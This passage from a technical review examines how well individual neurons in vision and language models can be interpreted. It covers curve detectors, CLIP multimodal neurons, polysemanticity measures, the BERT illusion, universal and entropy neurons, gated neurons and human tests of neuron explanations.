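*Feature Visualization* reconciles the two results by reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. This was an informal judgement without counts, and the article's examples of random directions were hand-picked. But it fits the rotation test, where a fifth as many concepts remained. Some directions between neurons are also clearly meaningful. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic.

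The number of readable units in a network depends on its training and size. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects, possibly because a scene contains many objects. A network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which suggests that units represent what the task requires. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and simplifying the final stage produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy. Widening the layer further to 2,048 units added few new concepts. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that the technique lets the network easily rotate its axes during training.

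### Curve detectors

For a few neurons, there is much more evidence than overlap with labels. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that a family of InceptionV1 neurons detects curves. Two are optimised images and photographs sorted by activation, and the other five involve drawn curves, rotated photographs and the network's weights.

Drawings allow more control than photographs, so *Curve Detectors* rendered curves of many orientations and radii and measured each neuron's response. Some simple drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. They also responded to angles, but the response grew as the corner was rounded into an arc, which suggests that the neurons respond to curvature as well as orientation.

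The layer has ten curve-detecting neurons, each with its own preferred orientation. When researchers gradually rotated a photograph that activated one of them, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. This is good evidence that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. However, changes in a curve that a person could barely see sometimes shifted a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

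The weights give evidence of what a neuron responds to that doesn't depend on a choice of test images. Curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. An early detector connects to a later one through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a matching piece of curve at each point of the arc. The weights along the arc are negative when the early detector prefers the opposite orientation.

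Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by building curve detectors whose weights they set by hand. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the originals. In the trained network, the later units that take input from the curve detectors include detectors of circles and spirals, as one would expect if the neurons represent curves.

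Olah and colleagues could not explain many of the smaller weights, and they do not rule out that the curve detectors respond to a second, rare stimulus. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but said they had only anecdotal evidence that different networks form the same features.

### People and ideas in CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has neurons that respond to much more abstract subjects than curves. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one near the end of the image encoder that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and a picture of the word "spider". An InceptionV1 neuron for faces, by contrast, barely responds to drawn faces or to text.

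The most detailed case study is of a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images across the neuron's range of activation and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Images of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags made its activation negative. Only four of the sorted images were about black and gay rights, so the researchers collected 20 more from an image search without first looking at the activations. These also produced negative activations.

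This neuron's strongest responses are selective, but it also responds weakly to associated subjects. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics and warn that the term "concept neuron" might lead people to overinterpret them.

In a random sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer, 76% were judged interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable parts, and the remaining 6% had no explanation yet. These figures depend on how broad a single concept can be. A neuron that responds to the colour yellow, to bananas and to the written word "lemon" has one theme, but a stricter judge might count three concepts. The judgements were also based mainly on optimised images and the examples that activated each neuron most, rather than on its full range of activation.

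OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* gives some evidence of how these neurons affect the output. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. We would expect this if the neuron contributes to that classification, but the writing also changes other activations, so the result doesn't isolate the neuron's effect.

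The companion article also reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor a simple combination of neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along some other direction or in a more complicated structure. CLIP also has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises, and instead represents each of them with several related neurons. A list of the neurons' meanings can therefore leave out things the model has learned, even in a layer where most neurons are readable.

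### Neurons with unrelated meanings

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows an early sign of mixed neurons, a unit whose optimised image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. It notes that such hybrids often came out the same regardless of where the optimisation started. The best-known case is still unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cats, foxes and cars.

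The unit's optimised images are the evidence against it detecting a visual property that cats and cars share. The images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, which would not be needed to activate a detector of, for example, paired circles such as a cat's eyes or a car's headlights. This argument is weaker than the case for the curve detectors because it rests on people's reading of a small number of images.

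InceptionV1 can mix unrelated features in one neuron even after an earlier layer has separated them, which suggests that the mixing isn't just a failure to tell them apart. Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars, with positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and from window detectors at the top. The next layer has no equally pure car detector. Instead, the car neuron feeds into several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a way to save neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

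The obvious interpretation of the weight from a window detector to a car detector is that windows are evidence for cars. Suppose instead that neurons A and B have five meanings each, which makes 25 possible pairs of meanings, and that the weight from A to B is 0.5. Whenever A has an activation of 2, it adds 1 to B's total input, whichever of A's meanings caused the activation.

Training may have produced the weight because one of the pairs is useful, and the other 24 may be side effects that other neurons cancel, or several pairs may matter. The weight is the same in each case, so working out what it does requires knowing which inputs occur together and what every other neuron adds to B.

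Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection to units that no single concept describes well in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). Their method matches a unit to a logical formula of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, of which 40 lie on cats, 40 on cars and 20 elsewhere, while cats and cars cover 100 pixels each. The score for "cat" is the overlap divided by the union, 40/160 = 0.25, and the score for "car" is the same. The score for "cat OR car" is 80/220, or about 0.36, so the formula describes the unit better than either concept does. Other formulas, such as "building AND NOT tower", make a description narrower.

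There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search builds them one concept at a time and keeps the ten with the highest overlap at each step. This can miss the best formula, because a good combination may begin with a part that scores badly on its own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest overlap.

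However, a formula found by a better search isn't necessarily a better explanation. Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best achievable score, since the shorter ones remain available, so some of the improvement may come from fitting chance patterns in the dataset. An OR in a formula can also mean that the neuron responds to unrelated things, as "cat OR car" suggests, or to a single concept that the dataset has no label for, as "sofa OR armchair" might.

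The original method also reduces each activation to above or below the threshold, so it explains only the strongest responses. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) discusses an extension that covers the rest of the range but needs 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways. The paper instead proposes a weighted sum of concepts, which can predict how strongly a neuron responds as well as whether it does.

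### Measuring how mixed a neuron is

Sorting neurons by hand is slow, and Network Dissection depends on a fixed vocabulary. Two studies from 2025 compute a score from a neuron's top images instead, using another network to judge how similar the images are. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop each image to the part that seems to have activated the neuron. A model such as CLIP then turns each crop into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm divides the crops into two groups. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the lists in each group, the polysemanticity score is

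$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \frac{s_1 \cdot s_2}{\|s_1\|\,\|s_2\|}$$

The neuron's score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two groups, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. A related measure, clarity, is the average similarity between all pairs of crops. In studies with more than 218 participants in total, the computed scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

Dreyer and colleagues applied these measures to the second-to-last layer of several ImageNet classifiers. ResNet18, which has relatively few neurons per layer, was more polysemantic, perhaps because its concepts must share neurons. A ResNet50 trained for longer had clearer neurons than the standard version. Vision transformers had less clear neurons than ResNets. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the activation function, since ResNets use ReLU and vision transformers often do not.

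Some of the difference between architectures could come from how the images were cropped rather than from the neurons. The cropping method was not available for vision transformers, so the researchers used a rougher approximation based on enlarged activation maps. Looser crops would contain more background, which lowers the clarity score.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, set a more demanding definition. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a unit, group them into two to five clusters, and multiply three scores:

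$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}$$

$\hat{S}$ measures how well separated the clusters are, and $\hat{Q}$ measures how closely they follow the dataset's class labels. $\hat{D}$ measures how much better each cluster matches its best verbal description than the next best. Each score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meant to represent chance, so a unit at chance on all three would score 0.125 overall. In a ResNet-50, the median score for units in the last of the network's four stages was above the 75th percentile for the stage before.

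There are reasons to doubt this trend. To estimate the $\hat{S}$ expected by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patches' representations at random. But rotation doesn't change the distances between patches, which alone determine how separated the clusters are, so the comparison cannot show how much clustering to expect by chance. The other two scores are higher for units whose clusters match classes or have clear names. Late units respond to things like dog faces and car wheels, while earlier ones respond to textures that occur across many classes. The later stage could therefore score higher because its concepts are easier to name, even if its units were no more mixed. The ranking of units was also unstable, with a correlation of only about 0.42 between rankings from 40 and from 50 patches.

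Gupta and Kumar tested ten high-scoring units by replacing the patch that most activated each one. Activation rose when the new patch came from the same cluster and fell when it came from the unit's other cluster. This is puzzling, because a unit that responds to both kinds of patch should still activate reasonably strongly when one replaces the other. Perhaps the surrounding image matters, or some of these units respond mainly to one cluster.

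Neither study reports what share of neurons is mixed, and the two definitions can give different results for the same neuron. A unit that responds to two breeds of dog would score low on Dreyer and colleagues' measure if CLIP represents the breeds similarly. It could score fairly high on Gupta and Kumar's index, because the breeds are separate classes with separate names. Gupta and Kumar's trend therefore need not conflict with the AlexNet results, where people could describe more of the units in the last layer than in any earlier one. A late unit for dogs is easy to describe even if its top images divide neatly into breeds.

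## What the neurons of language models respond to

Feature visualisation does not work well on text because tokens come from a fixed list, so a program cannot adjust them gradually as it can a pixel's brightness. It can climb the gradient on the list of numbers that a language model turns each token into, but the result usually matches no token. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens at the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5. The first token gives an activation of 0.5. One step of size 1 along the gradient leads to (2, 1), where the activation is 2.5. The nearest token is still the first one, so converting the result back to text returns the activation to 0.5. There are also too many possible texts to try them all. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens.

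Researchers therefore rely mostly on dataset examples and on the neuron's output weights. A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, and the model's last step multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, to get a logit for every token. If we ignore later layers and the final normalisation, the neuron changes the logits by

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx a\,W_U w_{\text{out}}$$

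Sorting the entries of $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives the tokens that the neuron promotes most and those that it suppresses most.

Researchers found early examples of interpretable neurons in recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. According to Barez and colleagues, Andrej Karpathy and others inspected individual neurons by hand in 2015 and found some that tracked quotations, brackets and the length of the current line. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the next character of product reviews. These findings showed that language models contain some interpretable neurons, but not how common they are.

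### Several patterns per neuron

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) randomly sampled ten neurons from each of the 16 MLP layers of a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most. A graduate student then described every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25.

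The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, most patterns were superficial. For example, one neuron's examples all ended in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more of the patterns were about meaning. One neuron's examples were about television shows but shared no obvious wording. Removing the last token of an example also changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which fits the students' labels.

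The patterns counted for a neuron can be related, so an average of 3.6 patterns does not mean 3.6 unrelated concepts. The examples for one neuron were about the military and ended in "base" or "bases", which could count as one pattern or two. A pattern also needed to appear in only three of the 25 examples, which is a low bar. Geva and her co-authors argued that randomly drawn sentences would rarely share a pattern that often, but a neuron's top sentences are not randomly drawn. They all lie far along one direction, and sentences at the far end of any direction might resemble each other.

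The output weights were informative only in the upper layers. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the token it promoted most with the token that actually followed in its top example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from guessing. In one of the clearer cases, a neuron most promoted "each", which was the next word in 68% of its top 50 examples. The lower layers may encode words differently from the final layer, in which case multiplying their output weights by $W_U$ gives meaningless rankings.

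Even when a single neuron's output can be interpreted, it is only one of many that the layer combines. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the layer promoted most was not the word that any single neuron in it promoted most.

### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared neurons with random directions in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a marker at the start of the sentence, and treated each number as a neuron.

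Three sets of text each suggest a clear label for neuron 221, but the labels are unrelated. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date, like one about a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of sentences from novels, the top ones described a character taking out an object, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

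To find out how common this was, the team added a fourth dataset and had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Two people judged each set.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
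| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

People's tendency to see patterns everywhere only partly explains the patterns they found. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. The patterns also changed with the data, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

The illusion arises mostly from the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences about the same thing form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from a few clusters and to have something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so a different cluster lies furthest along the direction in each one. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of all top examples, so Bolukbasi and colleagues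 checked whether a few odd sentences were responsible for the illusion. It persisted when they removed those questions, and even when they removed the most unusual 10%.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. For about 1.6% of word–neuron pairs, the word became steadily more frequent in all four datasets or steadily less frequent in all four. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in a single dataset, and almost none would in all four. Most of the trends found in all four datasets involved common words such as "can" and "is", and a neuron's top ten sentences would not reveal them.

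The illusion undermines the weakest claim people make about a neuron, that it detects whatever its strongest inputs have in common. Those inputs do resemble each other, but the resemblance may depend on the dataset as much as on the neuron, so it is poor evidence for the stronger claim that the neuron responds selectively over its whole range. The experiment did not change any activations, so it did not address the strongest claim, which is about the neuron's effect on the output.

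This result may not extend to MLP neurons, because the numbers that Bolukbasi's team studied are more like entries of the residual stream. There was little reason to expect those entries to be more meaningful than random directions, but MLP neurons might be, as AlexNet's neurons were when Bau and colleagues compared them with rotated directions. Still, Geva's study of 160 neurons used a single dataset and did not test random directions, so some of the 3.6 patterns per neuron may have the same origin.

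### Neurons shared by many phrases

Another approach begins with a concept and looks for neurons that predict it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations of at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe picks out a single neuron. They tested more than 100 properties on seven models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

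Some of the probes were meant to detect phrases such as "social security", which means something different from its two words apart. In the early layers, many single neurons distinguished such a phrase almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated word combinations. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at its top examples would have missed this, because 16 of the top 20 in a search of 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

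A group of such neurons can still identify a phrase. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and for a thousand other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for everything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed, although each neuron alone was ambiguous. This works well for phrases because only one two-word combination can end at any given token, so the neurons never have to represent two at once. The team regards this as an example of superposition and thinks that early layers use it to reassemble tokens into words and phrases, an idea from earlier work on a network with an unusual activation function, SoLU.

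Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to have a single role, such as responding to French text or to code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Ablation supported these interpretations. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Presumably other neurons in the larger model carry much of the same information.

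This is better evidence than a row of top examples, because it covers both the neuron's selectivity and its effect. Gurnee and colleagues still do not call the neurons monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons do not fire inside comments. Rare additional meanings are especially hard to rule out. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were so rare in the probe's test data that they hardly affected the score.

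### Neurons that recur across models

If a neuron's role reflects something about language and not an accident of training, other models should have a similar neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For every neuron $i$ in one copy, they searched each of the others for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. Because the best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly rotating each layer of the other copy:

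$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with an original neuron $j$, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a rotated one. The researchers counted a neuron as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model, but was 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2.

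Universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. The most common kind, found mainly in the first two layers, responded to one particular word or part of a word. Others responded to a letter, to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to a subject such as Canada or Japan. These neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally activated strongly, as expected of neurons that respond to one specific thing.

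The remaining 95% or more may still be interpretable. One model might split between two neurons what another combines in one, and then neither of the two would correlate strongly with the single neuron. A neuron with a high correlation may also have more than one meaning, because the correlation mainly reflects what activates the neurons most often. Gurnee and colleagues found near-duplicate neurons within a single model and suggested that the duplicates might share one common feature but differ in their rarer ones.

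A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and more than 80% were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly raised the loss, and ablating those in the first layer changed the predictions most.

### Neurons known by their effect

For some neurons, the effect on the output is easier to describe than the input. In the 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the later layers whose output weights raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Others, concentrated in the very last layers, lower the logits of such a set. The neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year, so someone looking only at their top examples would conclude that they predict years. The researchers think that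 these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, which would let them correct an overestimate by other neurons.

Entropy neurons hardly favour any token, but regulate how evenly the model spreads probability over its predictions. They rely on a normalisation step just before the logits, which subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

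$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}$$

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the small version of GPT-2 has about a dozen directions in its 768-dimensional stream that $W_U$ maps almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, so their output barely affects the logits directly. But it increases the standard deviation, which shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 2. The first has a probability of 88%. If a neuron's output doubles the standard deviation, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%, so the prediction is less confident but the ranking stays the same.

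To test this explanation, the team replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference to how much the replacement affected the loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The team found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

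One entropy neuron becomes active when GPT-2 processes repeated text. The researchers fed the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, and its predictions were much more confident the second time. When they kept the neuron from rising above its average for the first pass, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron thus limits the model's confidence, which makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents the very large errors that occur when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong token.

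Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift the predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. One in a Pythia model suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the predictions closer to those frequencies, apparently because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur.

The evidence for the causal claim is stronger for these neurons than for most neurons with a neat label. A reader would learn almost nothing about an entropy neuron from a list of the words it promotes. But these specialised neurons are in the last layer, where only the normalisation and the unembedding lie between a neuron and the output, so their effects are much easier to trace than those of earlier neurons.

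### When the sign changes the meaning

GPT-2 and Pythia neurons each have one list of input weights, and their activations are never strongly negative. Many newer open models, including the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, use gated neurons with two lists. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the contribution of a typical gated neuron as

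$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish is similar to ReLU, but dips below zero for moderately negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28. If the gate term $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ is 3 and the input term $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the input term is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream instead of adding them.

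One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "when" by activating negatively. Its gate term is positive if the residual stream does not already point towards "when". If the stream points towards words about time, the activation is negative and "when" becomes more likely. If it doesn't, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. A researcher who looked only at the highest activations would see just the texts in which the neuron suppresses the word.

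Each of the two terms can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows examples for each combination separately. The paper uses the tool to examine a neuron in the last layer of an OLMo-7B model. The neuron's output weights promote "again".

| Gate term | Input term | Effect on "again" | What the strongest examples have in common |
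|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | promotes | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | suppresses | the next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | positive | suppresses | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | promotes | "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once" |

The second combination accounted for 67.7% of cases. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the terms to have the same sign because the two lists of input weights are so similar. The fourth combination is the easiest to interpret and occurred 17.3% of the time, but its activations are weak because it depends on Swish's small negative values. A list of the highest activations would show only the first combination, where the top two examples are the word "door" and the end of "volcanoes". The neuron would therefore look impossible to interpret, even though part of its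 behaviour has a simple description.

Nobody has established how many gated neurons behave like this. For their case studies, Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all of them in the last few layers. The 2025 paper also compares the input and output weights of every neuron in 12 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of the neurons write in a direction similar to one they read, and in some of the earlier layers half of them do. Most of these neurons strengthen or extend what is already in the stream. This comparison doesn't depend on a choice of dataset, so it avoids the BERT illusion, but it only shows how a neuron's output relates to its input, not what either means.

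In the gated models, neurons that remove the direction they detect are mostly in the last layers, whereas in GPT-2 they are mostly in the early layers. Conclusions drawn from GPT-2 may therefore not hold for newer models.

Some recent work is more optimistic about neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that MLP neurons can be interpreted almost as easily as learned directions. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network may not use a feature that is easy to describe in words. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by how easy they were to interpret. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B chose a singular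 or a plural verb.

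## How explanations of neurons are tested

A neuron can be easy to describe even when the description is wrong. A correct description should help people predict which inputs activate the neuron, and perhaps how changing its activation affects the model's output. Finding a plausible label for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly doesn't test either prediction.

### Can people predict which image activates a unit?

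*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forced-choice test that later studies have reused. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1, and on the other, nine that produce activations at the low end of its range. These reference images are either photographs or images made with the 2017 feature visualisation method. Two new photographs appear in the middle, and the participant has to pick the one that strongly activates the unit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

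Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with optimised images. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a baseline. People who knew such networks well did no better than others. Results were also much the same for units that the 2017 article had singled out as especially interpretable. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that optimised images may help less because the network processes them so differently from photographs.

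However, photographs have an advantage in this test because the two images people choose between are also photographs. Someone can match one beach scene to nine others without knowing whether the unit responds to the sand or the sky. Feature visualisation is supposed to distinguish between these possibilities, so a fairer test would require people to know which part of the image the unit responds to.

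Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, ran such a test with 323 online participants. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a different part of each with a square of average colour. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

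| Task | No references | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, many references | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between two photographs, one reference | – | 65% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Optimised images helped people no more than photographs did, even on the task that should have suited them best, and neither helped much. People already scored 60% without any reference images, perhaps because covering the main object in a picture often lowers the activation. The 90-by-90-pixel squares were also too large for the test to show whether people knew that a unit responds to an eye rather than to the face around it.

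### Larger models and harder choices

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is small by current standards. Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so features have less need to share them. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the forced-choice test on nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some models had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They tested 767 randomly chosen units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

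People scored about 80% for all nine models when given photographs as references. They did no better with any of the newer models than with GoogLeNet, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every model where the researchers compared them. Optimised images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, which fits the suspicion that the noise in feature visualisation is related to adversarial examples.

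People achieve some of that 80% accuracy by ruling out the photograph that resembles the least activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. This shortcut still worked, so people scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

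The original scores were 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer did better, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet. But subtraction may not be the right correction. Suppose that recognising the right image and ruling out the wrong one are independent, and that people guess when they can do neither. The ResNet's score of 83% then means that people knew the answer in 66% of trials and guessed in the rest, and its 60% baseline means that elimination alone was enough in 20%. To reach 66%, people would have to recognise the right image in about 57% of trials. The same calculation also gives about 57% for the transformer, so on these assumptions there is no difference between the two networks.

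The test is also easy by design, because the two photographs come from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues ran harder versions on two of the nine models, taking the photographs from less extreme percentiles (the 99th, 95th or 85th) and leaving the references unchanged. At the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and was close to chance with optimised images. It fell further at lower percentiles. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than almost all others, so people understood only a very small part of the unit's range. When people understood a unit well in the easy version, they often didn't in the harder ones.

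The researchers considered whether this was unfair, since the less extreme images might reflect a different kind of behaviour from the references. They decided it was not, because the activations they examined had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump at the high end. This is not conclusive, because several features mixed in one unit can also produce a smooth curve. The drop in accuracy might come from polysemantic units, or from the less extreme images containing less of the same thing.

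Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out a wrong image. In one, participants click on the part of a new image where they expect the unit to respond. In the other, they describe the unit in their own words. The units were directions found by sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, not neurons. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click score was 86 for an ordinary image classifier and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of the same size. People's confidence that they understand a unit is weak evidence that they do, since participants were most confident in their descriptions of units from DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score.

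### Replacing the participants with a program

Running the forced-choice test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated it with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between an image $q$ and a set of references $E$. The two sets of references are $E^+$ (strongly activating) and $E^-$ (weakly activating), and the two images to choose between are $q^+$ and $q^-$. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

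$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human responses. The probability is high when each image resembles its own set of references more than the other set. A unit's score is the average over 20 pairs.

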